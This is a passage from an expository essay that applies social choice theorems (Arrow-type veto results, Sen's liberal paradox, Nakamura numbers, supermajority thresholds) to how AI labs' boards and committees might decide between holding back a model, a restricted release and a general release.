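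- The rule compares every pair of options, with ties allowed, and is acyclic for every combination of rankings.
- It satisfies independence and neutrality, and it is monotonic, meaning that extra support never hurts an option.
- There are at least as many options as voters.

Some voter then has a veto over every pair of options. The theorem does not require weak Pareto. If there were three voters and none had a veto, any two who agreed could always overrule the third, because monotonicity guarantees this for some pair and neutrality extends it to every pair. But on the three-member board in the first section, each option lost to another by two votes to one, so the rule would produce a cycle, contradicting the assumption that it is acyclic. With more voters, the same rotation of rankings leaves exactly one person opposed at each step of the cycle.

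This version does not cover a board of nine with three options, but *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* and Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, both discuss a version for groups. If a rule never cycles, and the voters are divided in any way into no more groups than there are options, at least one group has a veto. For example, if the nine members sit in three blocs of three, say for safety, product and finance, at least one bloc must be able to block every change. No bloc of three can do that when six votes decide every pair of options, so the six-vote rule must cycle for some rankings.

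Kelsey's *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) extended both this theorem and a later one by Blair and Pollak to group vetoes, without requiring more options than people. Banks's *Acyclic social choice from finite sets* (1995) traced both Blau and Deb's theorem and Amartya Sen's paradox about individual rights to one earlier result that assumes only independence.

### A one-way veto that never cycles

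Without neutrality, Blau and Deb's conclusion fails. Suppose a company's chief executive and its safety committee each have one vote. Leaving h requires both votes, and if they disagree, h wins. Between r and g, an option also needs both votes to win, but disagreement leaves the two tied. The rankings are:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | r | h | g |
| Chief executive | g | r | h |

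Both prefer r to h, so r beats h. The committee prefers h to g, so h beats g. But the two disagree about r and g, so r does not beat g. Quasi-transitivity would require r to beat g, so the rule is not quasi-transitive.

But it never cycles, whatever the rankings and however many voters and options there are. In a cycle that included h, h would beat some option x, and a series of steps would lead from x back to h. Each of those steps needs unanimous support, so every voter would prefer x to h, and h could not have beaten x. In a cycle without h, every step would be unanimous, so each voter's own ranking would have to be circular, which is impossible.

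In this example the rule gives a sensible answer, since r is the only option that no other option beats. But the company can get a different result if it compares the options in stages. Suppose it first chooses r, the restricted release, over h, as both voters want, and then compares r with g and finds a tie. If the chief executive settles ties, the result is g, a general release. The committee could have stopped g in a direct comparison with h, but its protection depended on h being the alternative and weakened once r replaced h.

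Each voter can stop r or g from beating h, and can stop r and g from beating each other. Neither can stop h from beating r or g, because the other voter's preference for h is enough. Each voter therefore has a veto over only four of the six pairs, counting "g over h" and "h over g" separately.

Four is also the smallest number of ordered pairs over which any such rule could give its most powerful voter a veto. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, dropped neutrality and monotonicity and kept only acyclicity, unrestricted domain, independence and weak Pareto. They found that when there are more options than voters, some voter must have a veto over at least (m − n + 1)(m − 1) of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, where m is the number of options and n the number of voters. With two voters and three options, this gives (3 − 2 + 1)(3 − 1) = 4, the same number each voter has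 under the one-way rule.

| Voters (n) | Options (m) | Pairs someone can veto, at least | All ordered pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| 2 | 5 | 16 | 20 | 80% |
| 3 | 5 | 12 | 20 | 60% |
| 9 | 10 | 18 | 90 | 20% |
| 9 | 50 | 2,058 | 2,450 | 84% |

The share is 1 − (n − 1)/m, so it approaches 100% as the number of options grows. That number grows easily, because a restricted release to 200 customers is a different option from one to 2,000, and each can come with or without a given safeguard. But with nine individual members and a handful of options, the theorem adds little or nothing. It matters more when two or three separate bodies each cast one vote. The theorem also doesn't specify who holds the veto or over which pairs, so a company that wants to avoid cycles would do well to decide both itself.

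Biasing a rule can therefore narrow veto power, though perhaps by less than its designers hope. A neutral, monotonic rule that never cycles gives somebody a veto over everything once there are at least as many options as voters. A biased rule can leave a few pairs outside anyone's veto, such as those in which h is winning. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* notes that later authors replaced neutrality and monotonicity with other weak assumptions and still found veto holders.

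### Objections to independence

All of these theorems assume independence, and the case for it is weaker than its long use suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surprisingly little has been written to justify it. In Arrow's example, a candidate dies after the voters have ranked everyone, and the choice among the survivors should not depend on how people ranked the dead candidate. But independence also excludes information about options that are still available. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objected that it makes the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush in 2000 independent of what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

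The same objection applies to a release board. A member who ranks the options g, r, h and one who ranks them g, h, r both prefer g to h, but the first places r between them, which may indicate a stronger preference. Independence requires the board to ignore this difference when it ranks g against h.

Using such information can let members gain by misreporting their rankings. With three options, the Borda count gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place. Suppose five members rank the options g, r, h and four rank them r, g, h. Then g wins by 14 points to 13. If two of the four pretend to think g the worst option, g falls to 12 points and r wins, although nobody has changed their mind about r and g. Board members who know one another's views would be constantly tempted to do this.

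Holliday and Pacuit propose a smaller departure. Their weaker condition lets the verdict on two options change only if the new rankings create or strengthen a majority cycle that involves both. It leads to a method called Split Cycle, which takes all the pairwise majorities, finds each cycle and throws out the narrowest win in it. Suppose four members rank the options h, r, g, three rank them r, g, h, and two rank them g, h, r:

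| Pair | Winner | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| h and r | h | 6 to 3 |
| r and g | r | 7 to 2 |
| g and h | g | 5 to 4 |

The method discards g's narrow win over h, which leaves h unbeaten. Without r on the agenda, g would have won. The method avoids creating a veto holder by relaxing both independence and the demand for a full ranking. Holliday and Pacuit show that relaxing only one of them would not be enough.

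Another possibility is to drop the assumption that one fixed group preference lies behind every choice. In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, Gibbard (2014) traces the impossibility mainly to combining this assumption with independence. A board that treats each meeting's agenda as a fresh problem does not make the assumption, but it cannot promise that adding or removing an option will leave its other judgments unchanged.

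Members could also give grades instead of rankings. If each member grades each option "safe", "tolerable" or "dangerous", the board can compare the options by their median grades. This method satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. It requires members to mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If their standards might differ widely, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies.

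### Preferences on a caution scale

Unrestricted domain is the other condition to question. Simple majority cannot cycle on an odd-numbered board whose preferences are single-peaked on a scale from caution to openness. Duncan Black proved this in 1948 and showed that simple majority then always produces a full ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. On the board of nine, that is the fifth of the members' favourites in order from h to g. Under these restrictions, simple majority meets all of Arrow's other conditions.

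A caution scale does not make every biased rule transitive. The cautious rule in the first section produced a cycle even though nobody ranked r last. In the example of the chief executive and the committee, both rankings are also single-peaked, but the wins were not transitive. Both rules protected h against g more strongly than they protected r against g.

Removing that mismatch solves the problem. Step 1 in the spread of power has the committee rank r last, which no one on a caution scale does, so the committee can't gain the power to force a release this way. Its power can still spread in one way. Suppose the committee can make h beat g, its members rank the options r, h, g, and everyone else puts h last. Then r beats h by unanimous agreement and h beats g by the committee's power, so r must beat g. A committee that can make h beat g can therefore also make r beat g.

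A board can build this in by giving the committee a veto over every step towards openness and none over steps towards caution. A more open option then wins only if a majority of the nine and at least one committee member prefer it. Otherwise the more cautious option wins. This one-way veto always yields a full ranking if preferences are single-peaked and the veto covers the whole scale.

Supermajorities work the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hervé Moulin's device of "phantom" voters, imaginary members with a fixed ranking, and uses them to make the number of voters odd. Phantoms can also bias the vote. If two phantoms that rank the options h, r, g join the board of nine, a majority becomes six of eleven. Every step towards openness then needs six real votes, and Black's theorem guarantees a full ranking. In the first section, five members ranked the options g,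 r, h, one ranked them r, h, g, and three ranked them h, r, g. With the phantoms, h is the favourite of five voters, r of one and g of five. The median is therefore r, and the board stops at the restricted release instead of moving on to g.

Much depends on whether members see the options this way. Member 3 of the three-member board, who ranked r last, did not. Discussion may help, and the Encyclopedia cites empirical evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to a common scale. A company could also vote separately on questions that differ in kind, such as who gets access and what safeguards the model has.

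### Arrow's theorem in the boardroom

Company law shows why these results should be used with care. In 1983 the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel cited Arrow to argue that only shareholders should elect a company's directors. They wrote that voters with dissimilar preferences cannot reach consistent choices, and that a firm which chooses inconsistently is likely to "self-destruct". Shareholders, they reasoned, all want profit, so their votes should produce consistent choices. Other scholars used the argument against giving employees seats on boards. Someone could easily use it against Anthropic, where founders, investors, employees and a trust all have some say.

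Hayden and Bodie (2009), in *Arrow’s Theorem and the Exclusive Shareholder Franchise*, reply that the theorem shows only that some condition must be dropped, not which one. Excluding people because their opinions might produce a cycle drops unrestricted domain and makes the vote considerably less democratic, and Easterbrook and Fischel did not explain why that condition should be dropped before the others. Hayden and Bodie point out that letting one person choose the directors would also prevent cycles.

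A shared goal does not guarantee single-peaked preferences either. They imagine three equal groups of Yahoo shareholders, all of whom want to maximise profit:

| Shareholders | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Merge with Microsoft | Alliance with Microsoft | Alliance with Google |
| Second third | Alliance with Google | Merge with Microsoft | Alliance with Microsoft |
| Last third | Alliance with Microsoft | Alliance with Google | Merge with Microsoft |

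Majority voting produces a cycle because the groups disagree about the partners and about how much of Yahoo's own culture a deal would destroy. A board of safety researchers who all want to avoid a catastrophe could split in the same way over how to avoid it. Adding a group with opposed interests may even make cycles less likely. Hayden and Bodie suggest that if shareholders and employees vote together, they may all judge candidates on one scale from capital to labour.

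They also doubt that cycles are common. Early estimates assumed that every ranking was equally likely, which implied that almost a third of large elections with six options would be inconsistent. Studies of real votes have found far fewer cycles. A single member whose ranking doesn't fit the shared scale can remove the guarantee against cycles, but Richard Niemi showed that cycles become less likely as more voters share a scale, especially in large groups. This is less reassuring for a board of nine than for an electorate, and Holliday and Pacuit quote a 2014 review which found that researchers had hardly studied cycles in small committees and corporate boards.

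Finally, Hayden and Bodie argue that a cycle among candidates for a board does little damage, because the election still produces a director and the losing candidates in the cycle had no better claim to the seat. This is reasonable for an office that comes up for election again. It is less reassuring for a board that moves from h to r and then from r to g, if g means publishing the model's weights, because completing the cycle with a vote to return to h would not undo the publication.

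## When two bodies each own part of the decision

Arrow's theorem concerns a single rule for a whole group. A cycle can also arise when a company gives two departments the final say over different parts of one decision. The economist Amartya Sen discovered this problem while studying personal liberty.

### Sen's theorem

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from the idea that some choices belong to one person. If you want pink walls instead of white ones, you should have them even if most of the community disagrees. Sen's theorem combines two of Arrow's conditions, unrestricted domain and Pareto, with a new one, *minimal liberalism*. Pareto here means that if everyone prefers x to y, the group does not choose y while x is available. Minimal liberalism means that at least two people each decide between the options in at least one pair. From each such pair, the group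 does not choose the option that person likes less while the other is available.

No rule meets all three. Suppose Ann decides between x and y, and Ben decides between z and w. From best to worst, Ann ranks the options w, x, y, z and Ben ranks them y, z, w, x. Everyone else shares one of these rankings. Ann rules out y because she prefers x, and Ben rules out w because he prefers z. But everyone prefers w to x and y to z, which rules out x and z as well, so no option is left. If the two pairs share one option, the same argument works with three options. If Ann and Ben both have authority over the same pair, their decisions conflict whenever they disagree.

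In Sen's own example, one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* can be read by Prude, by Lewd or by nobody. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Each man decides whether he reads the book or nobody does. So "nobody" beats "Prude" by Prude's choice, "Lewd" beats "nobody" by Lewd's choice, and "Prude" beats "Lewd" because both men prefer it.

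The proof does not use Arrow's independence condition or require the group to rank the options, so relaxing those requirements, which helps with Arrow's theorem, does not help here.

### The same clash over a model release

Suppose a lab's safety committee runs the programme for vetted customers, so it decides whether a model the lab is holding back (h) should enter a restricted release (r). The product office decides whether to give a finished model a general release (g) or shelve it.

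| Body | Best | Middle | Worst | Last word between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | h | r | g | h and r |
| Product office | r | g | h | g and h |

The committee makes h beat r, the office makes g beat h, and both prefer r to g. This is a cycle, and whatever the lab does will override something:

| Outcome | What the lab overrides |
|---|---|
| h | The office's authority to choose g over h |
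| r | The committee's authority to choose h over r |
| g | The preference of both bodies for r over g |

Neither ranking is odd, because the committee wants as little exposure as possible and the office wants to sell the model but start carefully.

### Waiving authority or trading it

In 1974 Gibbard proposed that people should give up a right when using it would backfire. He appealed to the tradition of free contract, which lets people exercise their rights or trade them for something they want more. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, gives the exact rule. Suppose you have the right to choose x over y. You waive it if other people's rights and unanimous preferences could, in one or more steps, lead the group from x to an option other than y that you like no better than y. Gibbard proved that a rule can always respect both unanimity and unwaived rights.

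In the lab, the committee has the right to choose h over r, and the office has the right to choose g over h. If the committee uses its right, the office can replace h with g, which the committee likes less than r, so the committee waives its right. If the office uses its right, both bodies prefer r to g, so they replace g with r. The office likes r better than h, so it keeps its right. Then g beats h, r beats g, and nothing beats r, so the lab makes a restricted release.

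Changing the details of the rule can bring the impossibility back. The economist Jerry Kelly argued that nobody should have to waive a right merely because using it might lead to something equally good, and he revised the rule accordingly. Suzumura proved that no rule can satisfy the revised version for every combination of rankings, even without the Pareto condition.

Gibbard's rule also rewards threats. Suppose the office's true ranking is r, h, g, so it would rather shelve the model than launch it generally. If it admits this, the committee can safely choose h, and h is the outcome. If the office pretends to prefer g to h, the committee waives its right and the office gets r. Other departments will probably make such threats often if a safety committee backs down whenever one of them threatens something worse.

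The two bodies could also reach r by bargaining, since both prefer it to g, the only option left if each uses its authority. The committee could agree to a restricted release in return for a promise not to launch generally. The agreement would have to bind the committee, because it would still prefer h once the office had stood down.

Harel and Nitzan proposed in 1987 that people could trade their decision rights. The committee might take over the choice between g and h, and the office the choice between h and r. Each gives up a pair of options it ranks next to each other for a pair it ranks further apart. Now h beats g, r beats h, and both still prefer r to g, so the lab chooses r without overriding anyone. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, deny that this kind of trade counts as a libertarian solution. That objection matters less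 to a company, which did not divide up the decision to protect anybody's liberty.

### Rights as limits on what remains

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought Sen had misdescribed rights. In Nozick's account, a right limits the group's options instead of ranking them. People exercise their rights as they please, which fixes some features of the world, and the group chooses from the options that remain. In the lab, the committee's decision removes r and the office's removes h, leaving only g. Nobody has overridden the shared preference for r over g, because r is no longer available. This account is consistent, but the lab ends up with a general release, which both bodies consider worse than a restricted one.

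Gotoh and colleagues describe a related suggestion by Michael Farrell. If two options differ only in one person's private business, the group should treat them as the same and leave the choice between them to that person. This works badly for the lab. If h and r count as the same because the difference is the committee's business, and g and h count as the same because the difference is the office's, all three are the same and the lab has nothing left to decide.

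Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura turned Nozick's idea into a formal theory in a 1992 paper, reprinted in Suzumura's collection. They describe rights with a *game form*, which lists the actions each person may take and the outcome of every combination of actions. Their main example is the right to choose your own shirt. A conformist and a non-conformist each own a white shirt and a blue one, and neither knows what the other will wear. Both choose cautiously, so the conformist wears blue and the non-conformist wears white. Since the non-conformist wore white, the conformist would have preferred white too, so in Sen's account the outcome violates the conformist's right. But the conformist chose freely, and it is hard to see what right anyone has violated.

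For the lab, the game form might look like this:

| | Office does not launch | Office launches |
|---|---|---|
| Committee keeps the vetted programme closed | h | g |
| Committee opens the vetted programme | r | g |

If the two bodies act without knowing each other's choice, keeping the programme closed is at least as good for the committee as opening it, whatever the office does. The office expects this and launches, because it prefers g to h. If the office must act first, it launches for the same reason. But if the committee acts first and cannot reverse its decision, it opens the programme, and the office is content to stop at r. The order of decisions therefore determines whether the public gets the model.

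The game form explains how both bodies can keep their full authority and still regret the result. It does not remove the conflict with unanimity, which Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura believe persists "under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights". Sen replied that the important question is how society decides which actions to permit, which their paper deliberately leaves aside. A company has to answer that question when it writes its charter.

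### Officials with duties

Sen meant his condition for personal matters. According to Suzumura, Sen accepted that it would have little appeal for a choice such as whether to declare war. Releasing a powerful model is closer to that kind of choice than to a personal one such as painting a wall. Officials usually have authority because they know more about a question, or because the work has to be divided.

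The same clash can arise without any appeal to liberty, when a group gives experts or subcommittees the last word on particular questions. Dietrich and List (2004) proved this version in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*. In their example, half of a committee are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a threshold, and they judge that emissions do. The other half are experts on whether exceeding the threshold would cause global warming, and they judge that it would. The committee accepts both judgments, which together imply warming. Yet every member denies that there will be warming, because each half rejects the other's finding. The theorem holds even if a subcommittee has the last word only when all its members agree.

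One way to avoid the conflict is for somebody to defer. Sen's solution needs only one person who does not insist on preferences that conflict with other people's rights, and Dietrich and List need only one member who adopts the experts' judgments on the experts' questions. In the lab, a body that accepted both g over h and h over r would have to accept g over r too. The two bodies would then no longer share a preference for r over g, and the result would be g. Sen thought a group could ignore a unanimous preference if it came from meddling in other people's lives. That reasoning does not apply to a safety committee that would rather give a model to vetted customers than to everyone, because judging such questions is the committee's job.

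Whether the committee may waive its authority depends on its instructions. If it must keep harm as low as possible, it could be required to accept r to avoid g. If it may allow only releases it considers safe, waiving its authority would mean approving one it considers unsafe because of what another department might do. Trading its authority is even harder to justify, since officials hold their powers on someone else's behalf. At OpenAI, for instance, the foundation's board gave the safety committee its powers, so the board should decide on any trade.

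It is better for officials if the charter settles the conflict in advance. Dietrich and List suggest that a right should apply only when it does not conflict with other rights or with unanimous judgments. If the office's authority lapses in a conflict, h beats r and r beats g, so the lab holds the model back. If the committee's authority lapses, the lab makes a restricted release. Neither body has to bargain, and the charter's drafters have decided which mistake they would rather risk. A charter that fixes the order of decisions, as in the game form, also lets officials do their jobs as written.

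When authority rests on expertise, part of the choice is factual. Dietrich and List point out that a group should then ask whether the experts are right about their own questions more often than the whole group is when it is unanimous. The answer does not follow from their theorem, and it may differ between a technical question about a model's abilities and a commercial one about its customers.

### Checking a division of authority

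Two bodies can strictly rank three options in 36 combinations, and only two of these produce a cycle under this lab's charter. A cautious committee and a commercial office are quite likely to have one of those two. The other, in which the committee ranks the options g, r, h and the office ranks them h, g, r, is hard to imagine.

The lab could have divided its decision differently. With the same rankings, and counting the two options as tied when the bodies disagree about the remaining pair, the six possible divisions give these results:

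| Committee has the last word between | Office has the last word between | Unbeaten options |
|---|---|---|
| h and r | g and h | None |
| g and h | h and r | r |
| r and g | h and r | r |
| r and g | g and h | r |
| h and r | r and g | h |
| g and h | r and g | h and r |

Only the original division fails here. But Sen's theorem guarantees that each of the others fails for some rankings, so a designer needs to ask how likely those rankings are. The last division, for example, produces a cycle if the committee ranks the options r, h, g and the office ranks them g, r, h, and both rankings are plausible.

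The safest divisions give each body one step on the scale from caution to openness, so that one body decides between h and r and the other between r and g. A cycle can then occur only if somebody ranks r last, which nobody does if everyone sees r as a compromise. Vetoes also cannot produce a cycle if they all protect the same default, as when a chief executive and a committee must both agree to leave h.

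With more bodies, the decisions can form a cycle even if the bodies agree about nothing. This could happen in the original lab if a third department, legal, had the last word between r and g. Suzumura shows that the assigned powers are always compatible with one another only if they contain no such loop. Dietrich and List add that there is no conflict with unanimity if the bodies decide questions with no logical bearing on each other, but they expect this to be rare. The science website Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung proved the clash can survive even when the bodies understand the options differently, say because one sees a pilot scheme where the other sees a security risk.

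OpenAI's arrangement is close to a division by steps. The chief executive can withhold a model (h) rather than release it with restrictions (r), and the safety committee can rule out a general release (g) while allowing r. Trouble arises only if one of them ranks r last. A chief executive might rank the options g, h, r, preferring to withhold a powerful model rather than give it only to a few chosen customers. If the committee ranks them r, g, h, it insists on restrictions and the chief executive withholds the model, although both would have preferred a general release. If the committee expected this, it would have to decide whether to allow g without being sure that the chief executive was not bluffing.

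## Supermajority thresholds and what they buy

A lab that gives the whole release decision to one board avoids clashes between departments, but the board's votes can still form a cycle. A high enough vote threshold rules out cycles if it applies equally to every pair of options. If the threshold protects a default, as most do in practice, only unanimity can rule them out for every combination of rankings.

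### How many votes rule out a cycle

Under one neutral rule, one option beats another if at least q of the n members prefer it, and two options tie if neither gets q votes. Suppose the board of nine sets q at seven, and r beats h, g beats r and h beats g. Each win leaves out at most two members, so the three wins together leave out at most six. At least three members must then have supported all three wins, which is impossible because their own rankings would be circular. Three options therefore cannot cycle under this rule. Four options cannot cycle either, because four wins leave out at most eight members. Five options can cycle, because five wins can leave out all nine.

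A voting rule's *Nakamura number* is the smallest number of decisive groups that have no member who belongs to all of them. Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979 that cycles are impossible exactly when there are fewer options than this number. Under a q-of-n rule, a decisive group can leave out up to n − q members, so it takes n/(n − q) groups, rounded up, to leave everyone out at least once. If a decision needs seven votes of nine, the Nakamura number is 9/2 rounded up, or 5. Under unanimity, the number is infinite because no decisive group leaves anyone out.

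Once there are that many options, a cycle is easy to construct. Suppose the options are arranged in a circle, with each meant to beat the next, and each member opposes one of these wins, with no more than n − q members opposing any one of them. Each member ranks the options in order around the circle, starting with the loser of the win they oppose. Every win then has at least q supporters, so the options form a cycle.

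| Board | Votes required | Nakamura number | Most options that can never cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 members | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 members | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 members | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 7 members | 7 | infinite | any number |
| 9 members | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 members | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 members | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 members | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 9 members | 9 | infinite | any number |

The guarantee against cycles strengthens only at certain thresholds. On a board of nine, raising the requirement from five votes to six adds no protection, because three blocs of three can still produce a cycle among h, r and g. Requiring seven votes rules out that cycle. On a board of seven, requiring five votes is enough to rule out cycles among three options.

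A higher threshold can also leave a board undecided among several options. An option is in the *core* if no group with the power to change the outcome would agree to replace it. Raising the threshold can enlarge the core but never shrink it, because it cancels some wins and creates no new ones. Suppose a nine-member board splits into three equal blocs, which rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. Each option loses to another by six votes to three, so a seven-vote rule leaves all three in the core, and the board still has to find some other way to choose.

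### Policies with several dimensions

A release policy can vary in many ways, such as how many customers get access and how strictly the company filters their requests. If each of these is a dimension that can take any value within limits, there are infinitely many options, so the threshold can't be based on their number. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, showed that with m dimensions, there is always an unbeaten policy if and only if q is greater than (m/(m + 1))n.

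The theorem assumes that any blend of two available policies is also available, and that nobody likes a blend less than both of the policies in it. Preferences must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in a policy never sharply changes how much someone likes it. On a board of nine, the theorem then requires five votes for one dimension, seven for two or three, eight for four to seven, and unanimity for eight or more. For a finite list of T options, Greenberg showed that q must exceed ((T − 1)/T)n, which agrees with the condition given by the Nakamura number.

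Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, explain the worst case. In two dimensions, three equal blocs of voters sit at the corners of a triangle, and each voter prefers policies closer to their own corner. From any point outside the triangle, a move to the nearest point on it pleases everybody. From any point inside, a move to the nearest point on one of the sides pleases the two blocs at that side's ends. So two-thirds of the voters can always agree on a change. With m dimensions and m + 1 blocs, the share is m/(m + 1), which approaches unanimity as m grows.

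Few organisations set thresholds that high. Crès and Ünver observe that constitutions and corporate charters rarely require more than about 70%, even though political platforms can cover dozens of issues. One explanation is that the worst case arises only when voters' preferences form a few widely separated clusters. Caplin and Nalebuff's *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988) confirmed that cycles can occur under every threshold below 100% if preferences are unrestricted. It also showed that a 64% threshold eliminates all cycles if voters' attitudes are similar enough, which requires one assumption about each individual's preferences and another about how preferences vary across the population.

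If everyone prefers the policy closest to their ideal point, a straight line separates the average of all the ideal points from the voters who prefer a given rival policy to it. When the ideal points are spread evenly over a triangle, at most five-ninths of them, about 56%, can lie on the rival's side of such a line. For evenly filled convex shapes in more dimensions the limit rises, but it never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, so no rival can get 64% of the vote against the average. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, proved that the mean voter's favourite is unbeatable at 64% under considerably more general conditions. The ideal points do not have to be evenly spread, but their density must not have separate peaks.

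This result is useful for a large electorate, or perhaps for a listed company's shareholders. It is of little use to a board of nine, where 64% means six votes and three blocs of three can still produce a voting cycle. Nine people are too few to form a smooth distribution of preferences, and an organisation split into safety and product camps has the separate peaks that the theorem excludes.

Crès and Ünver offer another reason why moderate thresholds might be enough, which is that people's views on many issues tend to follow a few ideological lines. Crès and Ünver cite research showing that two dimensions account for at least 80% of the variation in US legislators' votes in almost every Congress. In their model, the links between issues and ideology are random. As the number of issues grows, the mean voter's position almost surely survives under simple majority, even in the worst case. A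 release board may be similar if members who want stricter filters usually also want fewer customers and longer tests.

### When the threshold protects a default

Now suppose that the board needs seven of nine votes to leave h, and that h stands if a proposal gets fewer.

| Number of members | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | r | h | g |
| 1 | h | g | r |
| 6 | g | r | h |

Eight members prefer r to h, and seven prefer g to r. But only six prefer g to h, so g cannot replace h. The board has a cycle at a threshold that would have prevented one under the neutral rule, because g and h would have tied, leaving g unbeaten.

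The outcome depends on the order of votes. Legislatures in the Anglo-American tradition generally use what Miller calls an amendment agenda, in which members vote between rival proposals and then between the winner and the status quo. On this board, g beats r by seven votes to two and then falls one vote short against h. The model is not released, although eight of the nine members would prefer a restricted release. The six who like g best could prevent this only by voting against g in the first round.

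If the board instead votes on r directly, r wins by eight to one. But if anyone can then propose g, g wins too, and the two members who rank r first end up with the option they like least. If they foresee this, they could join the one member who prefers h to r, and the three could block the restricted release. McGann describes the same behaviour in a 1987 experiment by Laing and Slotznick, where blocking groups defended a status quo that some of their members wanted to change, because the first change would have led to further changes they disliked.

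In the first section's example, requiring six votes to leave r as well as h stopped the cycle. That repair fails here, because g has seven votes against r. Raising the threshold to eight would fix this particular case, but another set of rankings would then cause the same trouble. For any board of n members and any threshold q short of unanimity, let q − 1 members rank the options g, r, h, let one rank them h, g, r, and let the remaining n − q rank them r, h, g. The votes are then:

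- r against h: n − 1 votes, which is at least q.
- g against r: (q − 1) + 1 = q votes.
- g against h: q − 1 votes, one too few.

With nine members and q = 7, this gives the board above. Unanimity is the only exception, because if everyone prefers r to h and g to r, everyone also prefers g to h, so h cannot survive.

The Nakamura number does not help because h wins too easily. Under the neutral seven-vote rule, each win in a cycle needs seven supporters. Any three groups of seven share at least three members, so a cycle of three options would require those members to have circular rankings. Under the biased rule, h needs only three supporters to hold off g. A group of three and two groups of seven may have no member in common, so a cycle can occur even if nobody's ranking is circular. A neutral eight-vote rule can therefore handle eight options without cycling, while a rule that requires eight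 votes to leave h can cycle with three.

The cycle depends on the member who ranks r last. If all members place the options on a scale of caution, a board that requires seven votes for every step towards openness is safe, as in the phantom voter case.

### How high, and in whose favour

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, gives the classic account of how to choose a voting threshold. A low threshold makes it likely that others will impose decisions that harm you, while a high one makes agreement slow and difficult, because more people must consent and each can hold out for something in return. The best threshold minimizes the combined burden of harmful decisions and bargaining. Only unanimity ensures that no decision harms anyone who voted, so Buchanan and Tullock regarded supermajority rules as a practical substitute for it.

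The political scientist Douglas Rae objected that this gives much more weight to the harm from unwanted decisions than to the harm from failing to make wanted ones. If the two are equally bad, simple majority is best. Suppose a release board's approval of a model gives each supporter a gain of 1 and each opponent a loss of L, and the board wants to release only when the total gains exceed the total losses. Seven supporters outweigh two opponents if L is below 3.5, and six supporters fail to outweigh three opponents if L is above 2. A seven-vote threshold is therefore right when an opponent stands to lose between 2 and 3.5 times what a supporter stands to gain. If L is close to 1, five votes are enough. This calculation includes only the members' own stakes, and most of the people a dangerous model could hurt have no seat on the board.

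Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, defend supermajorities while accepting that the usual kind needs a justification. They prove that no voting rule between two options can combine three attractive properties: equal treatment of the options, a veto for some minority, and no ties except when the votes are equal. Simple majority lacks the minority veto, while a supermajority rule with a default treats the options unequally, because a minority can block only a move away from the default. On a nine-member board that needs seven votes to release a model, three members can prevent a release, but it takes seven to prevent the model from being held back.

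The remaining choice is a symmetrical supermajority rule, under which either option needs seven votes to win and any other result is a tie. Goodin and List favour it when there is no good reason to privilege one side. They acknowledge that leaving a question undecided still has consequences, and cite Ukraine's 1994 parliamentary election, where candidates needed the support of more than half of all registered voters. Low turnout left many seats empty, which in effect helped the Communists.

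They propose deciding beforehand what a tie will mean. In one example, a state officially approves a mild drug if it is 90% certain that the drug works, bans it if it is 90% certain that the drug does more harm than good, and otherwise allows its sale without endorsement. A release board could similarly require seven votes to choose g or h, and otherwise fall back on r. They also suggest passing tied questions to a separate body, as when an appeals court divides evenly and the lower court's ruling stands.

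A supermajority threshold shifts power even when it is the same for both sides. In *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, Kwiek (2012) analysed a committee that has no default and votes repeatedly until one side reaches the threshold, although each extra round leaves members worse off. Under simple majority the median voter determines the result. Under a supermajority rule more extreme voters do, presumably because they have more reason to continue to another round. The analysis also gives a reason against simple majority, which is that the result doesn't reflect how strongly people feel.

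McGann objects that a supermajority threshold cannot protect minorities in general. It protects those who like the status quo or are large enough to block a change, and it can make other minorities worse off. In one of his examples, eight voters sit at the corners of a triangle, three at a, three at b and two at c. Under simple majority, any two corners can form a winning coalition, so the two voters at c have as much bargaining power as anyone. If a proposal needs six votes, the voters at a and b can decide everything between them, and those at c lose all influence. If it needs seven, no point inside the triangle can be replaced, so whoever had influence when the status quo was set keeps what they won.

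The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg makes a related charge in *Counting the Many*, which traces supermajority rules to medieval attempts to avoid the problems of unanimity. Supermajority rules treat all ballots alike, as a defence of them in Law & Liberty notes. But if three identifiable people will always prefer to hold back a model, a seven-vote rule gives them nearly the same power as a safety committee with a formal veto.

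Whether that is a fault depends on the default. A high threshold is easier to justify for publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible, than for every minor update. McGann adds that the default may not stay the same, because technology can change the effects of an unchanged rule. Holding a model back in March may keep a dangerous ability out of circulation. If competitors have released similar models by December, holding it back may only send customers elsewhere, yet the same three members can still insist on it. Those who set a threshold should therefore also set a date for reconsidering what it protects.

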